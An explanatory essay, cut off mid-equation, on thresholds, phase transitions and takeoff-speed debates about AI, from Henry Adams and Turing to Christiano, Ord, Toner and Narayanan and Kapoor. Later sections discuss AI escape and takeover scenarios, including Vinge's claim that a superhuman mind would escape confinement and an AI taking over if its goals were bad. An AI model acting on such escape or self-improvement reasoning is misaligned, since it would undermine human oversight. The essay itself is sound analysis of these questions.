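# Thresholds and phase transitions as models of technological change, and how they shape expectations about AI

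## Thresholds, phase transitions and steady growth: what each model says

People who write about technology borrow two models of how change happens, thresholds and phase transitions. A *threshold* is a value at which something changes in kind or a rule starts to apply. A *phase transition* is a change of a whole system from one regime to another as some condition passes a critical value, where a *regime* is a state in which the system's behaviour follows one stable pattern. A simpler alternative to both is steady growth, in which a technology improves at much the same rate every year and no date in its history matters more than the dates on either side.

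The choice of model currently matters most for artificial intelligence, because many people expect AI to reach some point after which the world is different. That point may be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most or all cognitive work, though definitions differ. It may be transformative AI, which is defined by its effect, a change in the world on a civilisational scale. Or it may be recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. People who picture any of these as a threshold will ask when AI will cross it, while those who picture a slow transition will watch trends instead and may doubt that there is a single date to find.

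### Natural and set thresholds

A *natural threshold* exists in a system whether or not anybody knows about it. For example, water freezes at 0°C, and a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself once each fission sets off, on average, at least one more. A *set threshold* is a line people draw on a continuous scale for their own purposes. Examples include a speed limit, a pass mark, and the amount of computing power above which a law applies to an AI model.

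Drink-driving law shows that a set threshold need not match any sharp change in nature. The risk rises by degrees, but courts need a yes-or-no test, so lawmakers have to pick a number. The usual limit in the United States is a blood alcohol level of 0.08%, though the danger starts well below that. *05 BAC Law At-a-Glance* (2023), a leaflet from the US National Transportation Safety Board, reports that drivers between 0.05% and 0.079% have at least seven times the risk of a fatal single-vehicle crash that sober drivers have. Lawmakers can also change the limit. In September 1999, according to Zador, Krawchuk and Voas (2000), 31 states had a limit of 0.10% and another 17 had a limit of 0.08%. Utah has since lowered its limit to 0.05%.

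People often set a threshold to keep a safe distance from a natural one. Environmental scientists who propose "planetary boundaries" try to place limits well before the points where the Earth's systems might change abruptly. Dialogue Earth's *Our bounded world* calls such an abrupt change "a hardwired feature of the Earth system", while the boundary is a human judgement about how close to it we are willing to go. A reader who sees a number in a regulation may confuse the two and assume that the number marks a natural change, when it only marks where the regulation starts to apply.

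### Water and magnets

Physicists describe a phase transition with two quantities. The *control parameter* is the condition that varies, such as temperature. The *order parameter* is a measured quantity that shows which regime the system is in, such as the density of a fluid or the strength of a magnet. The regime changes when the control parameter reaches its *critical value*.

Freezing is a familiar phase transition. *Phases and phase transitions in disordered quantum systems* (2013) explains that the properties of water change abruptly at the boundary between two phases, although the temperature or pressure changes smoothly. "Abrupt" here describes how water responds to temperature, not how long the change takes. Ice must absorb a fixed amount of heat, the *latent heat*, before it turns to water, and while it does so ice and water coexist at the same temperature. A pond can stay half frozen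 for days. An abrupt transition can therefore take a long time, which matters in arguments about whether a technological change was "sudden".

Other transitions are continuous. Above a critical temperature, a piece of iron has no magnetisation of its own. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, describes how the magnetisation of a simplified magnet grows from zero without a jump as the magnet cools past this temperature. The critical temperature is still exact, because the magnetisation is strictly zero above it and nonzero below it.

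The same magnet can also change abruptly. If it stays cold while an outside magnetic field slowly falls to zero and reverses, its magnetisation flips in a single jump as the field passes through zero. Whether the transition is abrupt or continuous therefore depends on which condition varies, as well as on the material. Water can also change abruptly or continuously. At high enough pressure, the difference between liquid and gas disappears, and so does the jump between them.

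Passing the critical value does not guarantee that anything happens. Pure water can stay liquid far below its freezing point because, although ice is the more stable state below 0°C, freezing needs somewhere to start. Science News' *Supercooled liquid water hits record low* describes how this "supercooled" water solidifies the moment it touches a dust grain or the wall of an ice cube tray. Earlier experiments had found liquid water at −38°C. Science News Explores' *Very-sub-zero water* reports a later record of −46°C, measured by researchers who fired laser pulses at tiny droplets. Someone who knows both the water's exact temperature and the exact critical value could still be wrong about when it will freeze.

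### Hysteresis, and a dispute about lakes

Some systems that change state at a threshold do not change back when conditions return to that threshold. Physicists and ecologists call this *hysteresis*. Kuiper, van Altena and colleagues (2015), in *Food-web stability signals critical transitions in temperate shallow lakes*, used a computer model of an average shallow lake, calibrated on more than 40 real ones. As they increased the amount of phosphorus flowing in, the simulated lake stayed clear and full of plants until the load reached 3.7 milligrams per square metre per day, then collapsed into a murky state full of algae. When they lowered the load again, the lake stayed murky until the load fell to 1.3. Between those two values, the lake can be in either state, depending on its history.

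Ecologists would call each of those values a *tipping point*, which *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* defines as a critical value of some driver at which the current stable state loses its stability. A tipping point is thus a natural threshold, with an abrupt change on the far side of it. It can also be hard to see coming. In the model of Kuiper and colleagues, the chlorophyll in the water, one of the measures lake managers use most, hardly moved as the clear state approached its collapse. (The pattern of who eats whom did shift beforehand, but few managers measure that.)

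Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, found evidence against two alternative states in shallow lakes, which had long been the standard example of an ecosystem that has them. They gathered records from 902 lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States, and simulated what such records should look like with and without alternative states. If lakes switch between two states, averaging over more years should not make chlorophyll easier to predict from nutrients, but in the real data it did. For the 99 lakes with five years of records, nutrients accounted for about 71% of the variation in chlorophyll in single years and 84% in the five-year averages. The lakes also showed no sign of falling into two groups.

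Over a longer stretch of time, the best-known example of a sharp switch looked like a gradual response with a lot of noise. This weakens the case for assuming tipping points by default, although the mathematics of hysteresis still holds and an individual lake may still tip.

### Why small systems blur

Strictly speaking, no finite system undergoes a phase transition. Kadanoff explains that the quantities describing a system with finitely many particles come from finite sums of smooth terms, and such sums have no corners or jumps. A truly sharp transition appears only in the mathematical limit of an infinite system. This was not obvious to physicists in 1937, when the audience at a meeting could not agree on whether the standard theory could produce a sharp transition at all, and the chairman, Hendrik Kramers, put the question to a vote.

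Hohm (2026), in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks*, counts about 10²⁵ molecules in a bucket of water, enough to make the change at 0°C so steep that it is practically a jump. With fewer particles, the change spreads over a range of temperatures. Industries are small systems by comparison. A technology may have a few dozen leading firms and some thousands of products, so even if it has a natural threshold, we would expect the change to be spread out around that threshold rather than happen all at once.

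### A worked example: the random network

A critical value can be exact even when the outcome grows from zero. The simplest example is a random network, made by joining random pairs among a large number N of nodes. The control parameter c is the average number of links per node, and the order parameter S is the share of all nodes that belong to the largest connected cluster.

When N is very large, S solves the equation

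S = 1 − e^(−cS)

*Random Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2019) derives the equation from the probability that a node lies outside the largest cluster, which is 1 − S. A node lies outside only if none of the other N − 1 nodes connects it to the cluster. If any given pair of nodes is linked with probability p, so that c = p(N − 1), then each other node has probability pS of being both linked to the first node and inside the cluster. The probability that this is true of none of them is (1 − pS)^(N−1), which approaches e^(−cS) as N grows. Setting this limit equal to 1 − S gives the equation.

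S = 0 is always a solution. Plotted against S, the right-hand side starts at zero with slope c and then bends downwards, so it can meet the diagonal a second time only if it starts out steeper than the diagonal, which means c must be greater than 1. *How to calculate the main characteristics of random uncorrelated networks* also describes a second, non-zero solution that appears above the threshold. Intuitively, the threshold is 1 because a trail of links followed outwards from a node dies out if each node leads on average to fewer than one new node. If the average is more than one, the trail can go on indefinitely, as in a chain reaction.

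| Average links per node (c) | Share of nodes in the largest cluster (S) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.18 |
| 1.2 | 0.31 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 |
| 2.0 | 0.80 |
| 3.0 | 0.94 |

In the table, S rises steeply but without a jump, starting from zero exactly at the critical value, c = 1. Just above that value, S is roughly 2(c − 1), so a network with 1.01 links per node has about 2% of its nodes in the largest cluster.

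Real networks are finite, so the transition is less sharp, as it is in finite magnets. At c = 1 the largest cluster holds on the order of N^(2/3) nodes. That is about 10,000 nodes in a network of a million, or 1%. In a network of a thousand it is about 100 nodes, or 10%, and it would be hard to tell where the change began.

### Explosive percolation

Physicists call the joining-up of a network *percolation*. For some years, some of them believed that a small change to the rules would turn the continuous transition into a jump. Under the changed rules, two possible links are drawn at random at each step, and the only one added is the one that would join the pair of clusters with the smaller product of sizes. Large clusters then have trouble merging, so medium-sized ones accumulate, and when these do join, they join fast. In 2009, in *Explosive percolation in random networks*, Achlioptas, D'Souza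 and Spencer reported that this makes the transition discontinuous. Their simulations suggested that in a network of a million nodes, the largest cluster would grow from at most 1,000 nodes to at least 500,000 while the network gained no more than 20,000 links.

In *Explosive Percolation in Social and Physical Networks*, Friedman and Nishimura (2010) took the result to imply that giant clusters can appear essentially "without warning".

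The transition turned out to be continuous, with no jump. In *"Explosive Percolation" Transition is Actually Continuous*, da Costa, Dorogovtsev and colleagues (2010) studied a slightly stricter version of the rule and argued that S still grows from zero, but very steeply, in proportion to roughly the eighteenth root of the distance past the critical value. They simulated two billion nodes and concluded that even a network of that size was too small to show whether there was a jump. They estimated that in a network of 10¹⁸ nodes, a single link past the critical point would already put about a tenth of all nodes in the largest cluster.

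The next year, Riordan and Warnke (2011) proved in *Achlioptas process phase transitions are continuous* that no rule of this kind can produce a jump if it uses a fixed number of randomly chosen nodes at each step. They were not convinced by the earlier argument, which had assumed continuity at the outset. In their proof, a jump would require a fixed share of the nodes to be in medium-sized clusters just beforehand. Random picks soon join such clusters together, so those clusters cannot last long. Nor can clusters of a given size all vanish at once. If nodes built up in clusters of one size after another, some would therefore remain at every size, and these would add up to more nodes than the network contains. In a companion paper in *Science*, Riordan and Warnke added that related rules can produce a real jump if the number of nodes used at each step grows with the network.

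A "continuous" transition is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. Somebody inside a network of 10¹⁸ nodes would experience the explosive transition as a jump. Specialists also took two years to classify the change, even though they had complete data on a system whose rules they had written themselves, and nobody has data like that on a technology.

### How writers on technology use the words

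In physics, a phase transition happens at a sharp value, even when the order parameter changes smoothly. Writers on technology use the idea more loosely. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *The term AGI is almost useless*, identifies "predicting a phase change" as one of the two main uses of the term AGI. People use it to say that things are one way now and will be another way after AGI, without specifying the critical value. Toner recommends naming the milestone that would set off the change, such as fully automated AI research, and explaining why it would.

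"Transition" can also mean a gradual change with no threshold. In *Beyond the AGI Spectacle*, the computer scientist Amarda Shehu describes how email software went from filtering spam to suggesting replies to handling whole conversations, with "no single moment" at which it stopped being a tool and began to act as an agent. Many readers would call that a phase transition in the everyday sense, but it lacks the critical value a physicist would look for.

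From here on, "phase transition" has its meaning from physics, and the transition may be abrupt or continuous. Change with no critical value is gradual change. Every phase transition has a natural threshold, so the popular contrast between "crossing a threshold" and "going through a phase transition" is a poor one. To be checkable, a claim that AI will go through a phase transition needs a control parameter, an order parameter and a reason to expect a critical value. The control parameter might be the share of AI research that AI systems carry out. The order parameter might be the *time horizon* (the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes half the time) or the speed at which that horizon grows.

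### Four shapes a history can take

Historians and forecasters usually have a series of measurements over time rather than a control parameter, and the series can take several shapes. For example, a machine might improve by 5% a year for decades.

A **jump**, or *discontinuity*, is a sudden rise above the earlier trend. Its size is the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. If a new model of the machine is 63% better than the last, that is ten years of progress in one step.

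A **trend break** is a lasting change in the slope, with or without a jump. Say improvement goes from 5% a year to 15%. After one year the machine is less than 10% ahead of the old trend, a gap that ordinary noise could hide. After ten years it is about two and a half times as good as it would have been on the old trend. Trend breaks can matter more than jumps and still pass unnoticed when they happen. The Industrial Revolution is the prime example. *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in AI as Normal Technology by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, points out that annual growth averaged under 3% and was remarkable for how many decades it lasted. A continuous phase transition has this shape too. In the random network, S is flat up to c = 1 and then climbs.

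An **S-curve** starts slowly, speeds up, and levels off at a ceiling. The usual formula is y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))), where K is the ceiling, r sets the pace, and t₀ is when the curve reaches half of K. Absolute growth is fastest at t₀, but the underlying process doesn't change there. The percentage growth rate is proportional to the room left below the ceiling, so it falls throughout. At a tenth of the ceiling, it is still 90% of what it was at the start, so the early part of an S-curve is very hard to tell from growth without limit.

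A **steady exponential** grows by the same percentage in every period, so no point on it is special. The "knee" that people often see, where the curve seems to take off, depends on the graph's scale, and stretching the vertical axis moves it to an earlier date. On a logarithmic axis, where each step up multiplies by the same factor, the curve is a straight line.

The shapes can combine, which makes them harder to identify. A series of S-curves, each taking over as the last one flattens, can add up to nearly exponential growth. Steady exponential growth will eventually cross any threshold people set, but the growth itself doesn't change on the date it does.

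### Three questions to keep apart

Much of the disagreement about thresholds in technology comes from treating three questions as one: whether the cause is abrupt, whether the effect is abrupt, and whether people can see the change at the time.

A cause is sharp if the system begins to behave differently at an exact value or after a definite event. The random network has a sharp cause but a gradual effect. With drink-driving, the cause is gradual and the effect is sharp, since impairment rises by degrees but the legal consequences jump at a blood alcohol level of 0.08% because lawmakers set the limit there. So a sharp effect doesn't prove that the cause was sharp, and a technology whose effects were gradual may still have had a critical value.

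Whether people can see that a threshold has been crossed is another separate question. The supercooled droplet has passed its critical value but looks like any other water. The simulated lake looked healthy, on the usual measure, until it collapsed. AI as Normal Technology treats the atomic bomb as a proper milestone because it had clearly worked and its impact was immediate. By contrast, the essay argues that no threshold of AI capability will bring sudden impacts, that the economic effects will take decades to spread, and that people will be able to identify a system as AGI only in retrospect. This is close to the steady-growth model, though it concerns effects more than capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that recursive self-improvement, if it is possible, might bring some discontinuities, and they want early-warning systems for it.

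The record so far supports them, at least on visibility. Toner counts serious claims in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that AGI had already arrived, while other serious people still think it is at least a decade away.

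## How these images entered writing about AI, and who relies on which today

The idea that gradual change can produce something different in kind is much older than computing, and water was an early example. In the *Science of Logic*, which began to appear in 1812, the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel attacked the old saying that nature makes no leaps. He pointed out that cooling water stays liquid and then hardens, rather than gradually thickening like porridge. He thought something similar happens when a state's territory outgrows its constitution, which then stops working.

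Friedrich Engels turned this into a general law, the change of quantity into quality, in *Anti-Dühring* (1878). One of his examples was Napoleon's comparison of French cavalry with the Mamluks of Egypt. The Mamluks were better riders, but the French were better drilled. Two Mamluks could beat three Frenchmen, a hundred of each were an even match, and a thousand Frenchmen would beat fifteen hundred Mamluks. Engels took this for a leap, but only the winner changes abruptly. The value of drill grows smoothly with the size of the force, and at about a hundred men it overtakes the value of horsemanship. Similarly, in many reports that AI has "passed" people at some task, the system's score has been climbing for years, and nothing special happens to the system on the day that score overtakes the human one.

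### Henry Adams calculates the dates

The American historian Henry Adams went further than Hegel or Engels by trying to work out when the next change would come. His essay "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", dated 1 January 1909, appeared after his death in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. Its title comes from the phase rule of the Yale physicist Willard Gibbs, which relates the number of phases that can exist together in a mixture to the number of its components. Adams used the idea differently, treating human thought as a single substance that passes, like water, from one phase to another at critical points. To locate these points, he used "attraction" (the pull of nature's forces on the mind), acceleration and volume in place of the physicist's pressure, temperature and volume.

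Hatch explains in *History, Science, and Metaphor* that Adams took Gibbs to mean that a substance goes from one phase to the next with no state in between. So the analogy implied abrupt change before Adams looked at any history.

To get dates, Adams needed one change of phase that everybody accepted, and he chose the break between religious and mechanical thought. He admitted that historians place this break anywhere within a span of two hundred years or more, but he settled on 1600 for the start of the "Mechanical Phase" and 1900 for its end. Then he assumed a "law of squares", under which thought moves in each phase at the square of its speed in the phase before, and each phase lasts the square root of the number of years the previous one lasted. The Religious Phase before 1600 would then have taken 300², or 90,000, years. After 1900 an "Electric Phase" would last √300, or about 17, years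 and an "Ethereal Phase" about four more, bringing thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. Adams added that if the Mechanical Phase ran for another hundred years, thought would reach that limit in about 2025.

If the Mechanical Phase lasts L years, the final date is 1600 + L + √L + ⁴√L, so it is easy to see what drives the result:

| Assumed end of the Mechanical Phase | Its length in years | End of the Electric Phase | End of the Ethereal Phase |
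|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 270 | 1886 | 1890 |
| 1900 | 300 | 1917 | 1921 |
| 2000 | 400 | 2020 | about 2025 |

Adams suggested that a physicist might regard the phase as closed by about 1870, when the dynamo came into use, but he did not calculate the dates in the top row. If the phase closed then, thought had reached its limit about 19 years before he wrote the essay. The square roots add only 20 to 25 years to the starting year, so the forecast depends almost entirely on that year, which Adams chose by judgement.

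His evidence for the law was no better. He estimated that the power available to society grew a thousandfold between 1800 and 1900, which he described as ten doublings. But doubling every ten years is steady exponential growth of about 7% a year, which has no critical points.

Adams did say that he was guessing "merely for the amusement of guessing". He also noted, though his arithmetic left this out, that society had passed through its earlier phases without quite realising what had happened, except in slow social and political revolutions.

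Hatch shows that Adams had been looking for a sudden break for years before he found a symbol for it in the dynamos at the Paris Exposition of 1900. Hatch also found hundreds of articles on electricity in popular magazines from 1893 and 1900. Most of the writers treated it as one more useful servant of mankind. Adams had a better sense than they did of how much electricity would change, but this did not help him date the change.

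In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) count Adams as a forerunner of today's predictions about AI, though most histories of those predictions leave him out.

### Turing's atomic pile

Turing (1950) drew a more exact comparison from nuclear physics. He was answering an objection from Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century writer on computing, that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. He suggested that an idea put into a machine might die away like the note of a piano string, or that the machine might be like an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. A neutron entering a pile below critical size causes a disturbance that soon fades, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile.

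Turing thought that most human minds are "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply, and that a few are "supercritical" and can turn one idea into a whole theory. He then asked whether a machine could be made supercritical.

Unlike Adams's phases, this comparison has a definite control parameter, the average number k of new ideas that each idea sets off. Its critical value is 1, as it is for the links in a random network. Below that value, one idea from outside leads on average to 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) ideas in all, which is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Anyone who could count the ideas would therefore have some warning before k reached 1.

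Nobody knows how to count them, however, and Turing did not claim to. He described the passage as one of his "recitations tending to produce belief" and said it was not a convincing argument. His practical plan for building a thinking machine had no threshold. He estimated that about sixty programmers, each writing a thousand digits of program a day, might finish it in fifty years. That comes to roughly a billion digits, about the most storage he thought the machine would need.

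Turing used the pile to picture a machine that has ideas. The mathematician John von Neumann applied the idea of a threshold to machines that build other machines, in lectures published in 1966. He argued that machines below a certain level of complexity can only build simpler ones, while those above it can build machines more complex than themselves, and the process can become explosive.

### Good's explosion and Vinge's singularity

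I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war, put the argument in the form that people still use. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person in every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better ones, causing an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

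The definition is stricter than Good's argument requires. A machine that was bad at poetry but better than any engineer at designing machines would start the same process. This is why people who rely on Good's argument today usually talk about AI that automates AI research, rather than AI that is better at everything.

Good's argument also depends on the rate of improvement, which he did not specify. Even if each machine can design a better one, the process will fade like the neutrons in a small pile if each improvement is much smaller than the last or takes much longer to find. The next section looks at models that do specify a rate.

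B. V. Bowden argued on British television that there is no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make people in the usual way. I. J. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. He offered no calculation for this estimate of the gap between human intelligence and ultraintelligence, and much of the later debate is about whether he was right.

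The word "singularity" also goes back to von Neumann, who used it in a conversation that his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote down. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress. Vinge used the word more narrowly, for the point at which technology creates intelligence greater than ours. He expected progress to speed up after that, partly because the new minds would create still better ones in less time, and to lead to a "regime" as different from the human past as people are from other animals.

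Vinge argued that decades of steady improvement in computer hardware would lead to an abrupt change once a threshold was crossed. He based his dates on that improvement, and said he would be surprised if the change came before 2005 or after 2030. He expected the trigger to surprise even the researchers responsible, who might think they were only adjusting some parameters. There would be symptoms beforehand, such as machines taking over higher and higher levels of work. He said he could be wrong if nobody managed to automate the design of better hardware, in which case the hardware curves would flatten in the early 2000s and nothing would ever "wake up".

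The inventor Ray Kurzweil later extended the trend much further. As Fisher and Severini describe it, Kurzweil sees each technology as an S-curve, and technology as a whole as a cascade of S-curves that adds up to exponential growth. He puts the singularity in the mid-2040s. Since a steady exponential has no special point that could mark this date, Kurzweil set a threshold. He chose the year in which, on his projections, the machine intelligence produced would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. A different multiple would have given a different year.

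### Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on AI risk, argued about this in a long series of blog posts, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is the sound of something taking off very fast.) Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* sums up Hanson's view as a gradual revolution, like the agricultural and industrial ones. Many people improve many technologies, and each improvement leads to others, as gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to railways. Yudkowsky expected a single AI project to improve itself so quickly that the rest of the world could not keep up. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* later restated the problem as one about "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence a system gains by applying its intelligence to its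 own improvement, which is close to asking whether Turing's k is greater than 1.

In his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case for continuous change. He argued that before anyone has incredibly powerful AI, someone will have merely very powerful AI that is already changing the world. He also made a testable prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% in recent decades, so even the "slow" takeoff in this debate would be faster than any growth the world economy has had.

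Yudkowsky answered in a written discussion with Christiano in 2021. He said that an almost critical nuclear pile did exist before the first critical one, but only an hour before, and it gave no useful power. The Wright brothers also built prototypes, but none that flew at a fifth of the speed. He argued that after any fast takeoff, people will be able to look back and find something that came just before it. Christiano thought nuclear weapons were at the outer limit of what was plausible for AI.

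The sum 1/(1 − k) helps show where Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree. A pile at k = 0.99 multiplies neutrons a hundredfold, so a counter can show that it is close to critical, but it is useless for generating electricity. Yudkowsky's point is about usefulness, and in this respect AI seems more like Christiano's picture. A system that does half of a programmer's work is worth money, and companies already sell such systems. AI will therefore probably have large effects before any threshold. There could still be a threshold, because a technology can be useful for years and then change its behaviour once it can improve itself without help.

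Fisher and Severini argue that disputes like this are mostly about how history works and only a little about the technology. In the exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano, for example, each asked which past invention AI resembles. But Fisher and Severini's claim goes too far if it means that technical facts cannot settle anything, because people can measure how much AI speeds up AI research.

### Who expects one decisive threshold

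People who now expect a decisive threshold usually place it at AI that can do AI research by itself. Their best argument is that this threshold does not depend on anybody else adopting the technology. AI research happens largely on computers, inside a small number of companies that already use their own products. If AI can do all of that research, the companies can run as many AI researchers as their computers allow, and those researchers produce better ones. This could happen without any change in hospitals or railways. Unlike Adams's argument, this one has both a mechanism and a control parameter, the share of research that AI carries out.

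It is weakest on what research needs besides researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor's AI as Normal Technology mentions several possible bottlenecks, including the cost of computing power and data that can only come from dealing with people and the physical world. The paper also mentions researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas, which might keep them from the breakthroughs that matter. If AI takes over nine-tenths of the work but people still have to do the last tenth at their old pace, research can go at most ten times faster, however quick the AI is. The word "fully" in "fully automated research" therefore matters a great deal, and a company could be 90% of the way there for a long time.

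### Ord's hikers in the cloud

The philosopher Toby Ord expects a real change without a sharp boundary. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), he imagines hikers climbing a mountain that rises through the clouds. They notice a faint haze, which thickens until they can see only ten metres ahead, then nine, then eight. Later it thins out, and eventually they all agree that they are above the clouds. They could not have identified the moment they entered the cloud, but they certainly went through it. The idea of the cloud was also useful, because it led them to rope themselves together beforehand.

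In Ord's comparison, the cloud is AGI and the clear air above it is superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He thinks things are already "getting a bit misty". He notes that a February 2026 piece in *Nature* argued that the best current systems should count as AGI. Ord would set the bar higher but accepts that this is debatable.

In the terms used here, the hikers go through gradual change, because there is no critical height at which the cloud begins. Ord's point is that a concept can guide planning without one. This is a good answer to anybody who thinks that a vague term must be a useless one. It also answers people who would rather wait until the picture is clear, since Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the events are upon us, when only crude responses will be left. (His own forecast for when that will be is very wide.)

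The comparison assumes that there is one path up the mountain and that all the hikers are on it. For planning, Ord uses a threshold defined by AI's effects on the world, and gives three examples: AI could take over from humanity if its goals were bad, it has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or it has doubled the pace of technological progress. These could easily happen many years apart, and one might happen without the others. A government worried about unemployment would then need different plans and dates from one worried about losing control of AI.

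### The case that AGI is no milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor consider the vagueness of the threshold a minor problem, because they don't think much depends on whether we have crossed it. In their view, if a company announced AGI tomorrow, businesses and governments would have no reason to do anything differently. To affect the economy, AI has to become part of products that work, people have to learn to use them, organisations have to change how they operate, and lawmakers have to adapt the rules. These steps can happen only as fast as people and institutions change.

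They also argue that nobody can define AGI in a way that makes it both testable and important. In 2018, OpenAI defined it as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Such systems would certainly matter, but whether a system meets this definition depends on how the world uses AI, so no laboratory can test for it. Definitions based on how a system works inside are hard to check, while those based on test scores are easy to check but encourage companies to improve the scores without making the systems more useful. The objection also applies to Ord's threshold, since its effects become visible only after AI has spread. Ord could reply that somebody planning a career needs only a rough idea of when the world may change, not a laboratory test.

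Narayanan and Kapoor's most important distinction is between capability (what a system can do) and power (what people allow it to do). A model may be able to run a company's accounts, but it has no power over them until somebody gives it access. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that there is no level of capability at which people must lose control. They expect businesses to avoid using AI without proper oversight, and want regulation to support this where necessary.

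Vinge had argued the opposite in 1993. He thought any advance in automation brings such an advantage, in business or in war, that a country which forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He also did not think people could keep a superhuman mind locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to their homes by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do, and argued that they would eventually find a way out. If Vinge is right, enough capability will turn into power whatever people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for the systems that companies sell to ordinary businesses, where a business bears the loss from its own costly mistakes. Their argument is weaker for competition between governments, and for what a company does with its best models before anyone outside can use them.

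AI has improved quickly since the essay appeared in May 2025. That is consistent with the essay, because Narayanan and Kapoor expected capabilities to keep rising and their prediction was about AI's effects. Some of their evidence goes out of date quickly, such as their remark that nobody had yet released a useful AI agent for booking travel. Their argument from history is stronger, since electricity and computers both took decades to spread. It would be hard to defend if AI began to change most industries within a few years, or if AI research kept accelerating despite the bottlenecks they list.

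This matters a lot for policy. If the effects take decades, a lead of a few months over China is worth very little, so Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to concentrate on helping businesses use AI well. But such a lead could be extremely valuable if there is a threshold beyond which AI research speeds itself up.

### Toner's replacement for the single term

Toner also calls AGI a cloud, in her case a cloud of different meanings, but she uses the image to argue that people should stop using the term. From far away, it doesn't matter which meaning a speaker intends, because they all lie in the same direction. In the early 2000s, "general" AI was a useful contrast with programs that could only read postcodes or filter spam. Today's systems are inside the cloud. They satisfy some definitions and fall well short of others, so two people who both say "AGI" may mean entirely different things.

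Ord and Toner agree on more than their conclusions suggest, since Ord also says that the concept of AGI becomes much less useful as we get close. They differ about the shape of the cloud. In Ord's image, the hikers all climb through the same mist, but Toner points out that AI's abilities are very uneven. A system can be far ahead of people in one respect and far behind in another, so it may meet one definition of AGI years before it meets another. The evidence favours Toner here. If progress were even, serious people would not disagree by ten years or more about when AGI arrives, with some saying it is already here.

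In place of the single term, Toner offers four milestones that might set off a "phase change", each with a reason why it would matter. They are not equally easy to recognise:

| Milestone | Why it would matter, according to Toner | How easily people could recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research | It could lead to an intelligence explosion | Companies could measure it, but people may go on choosing goals and approving experiments |
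| AI as adaptable as humans | It could cause massive job losses that never reverse | Hard to say, because adaptability differs from job to job |
| Self-sufficient AI | It would not need people for energy or chips, and could do without them | Fairly easy, but very late for a warning |
| AI that is conscious or has moral status | It should change how people treat AI | No agreed test exists |

Splitting "AGI" into several milestones has therefore produced narrower terms that are still vague. Narayanan and Kapoor could add that the job losses in the table depend on how employers use AI, and not just on how adaptable it is. Even so, claims about a named milestone are easier to dispute than claims about "AGI", because they state a cause and an effect. For example, if AI research became fully automated and progress did not speed up, the prediction that automation would speed it up would clearly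 have failed.

Automated research is also the only item on Toner's list that all four camps take seriously. Those who expect a decisive threshold place it at automated research. Ord says that if transformative AI came as early as 2028, he would bet on a story in which a company had recklessly set off recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor, despite their doubts, want early warning of such self-improvement, and point out that definitions of AGI would not provide it. A system could count as AGI while being nowhere near improving itself, or it could start improving itself long before anybody agreed to call it AGI.

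## Mathematical models of AI that improves itself

Feedback alone does not create a threshold. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that better computer chips run better chip-design tools, and that the chip industry has had this loop for decades without an explosion. A feedback loop has a natural threshold when something works against it. In a nuclear pile, fission produces neutrons while absorption and leakage remove them. In AI research, better AI helps find the next improvement, but the next improvement is also harder to find, because researchers tend to find the easy ones first. Whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is stronger.

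### The standard model

Most models of this kind start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. In the AI version, A is the efficiency of the software, so if A doubles, a system of the same ability needs half as much computing power, or *compute*. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which is between nine and ten doublings.

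The growth rate of A, written g, is

g = k · R^λ · A^(−β)

where R is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the growth rate. Jones took λ to be at most 1, since people who work on the same problem at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate unless research effort rises to make up for it. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth therefore slows down for any β above zero.

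Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as efficient leaves room for twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

g = k · A^(λ−β)

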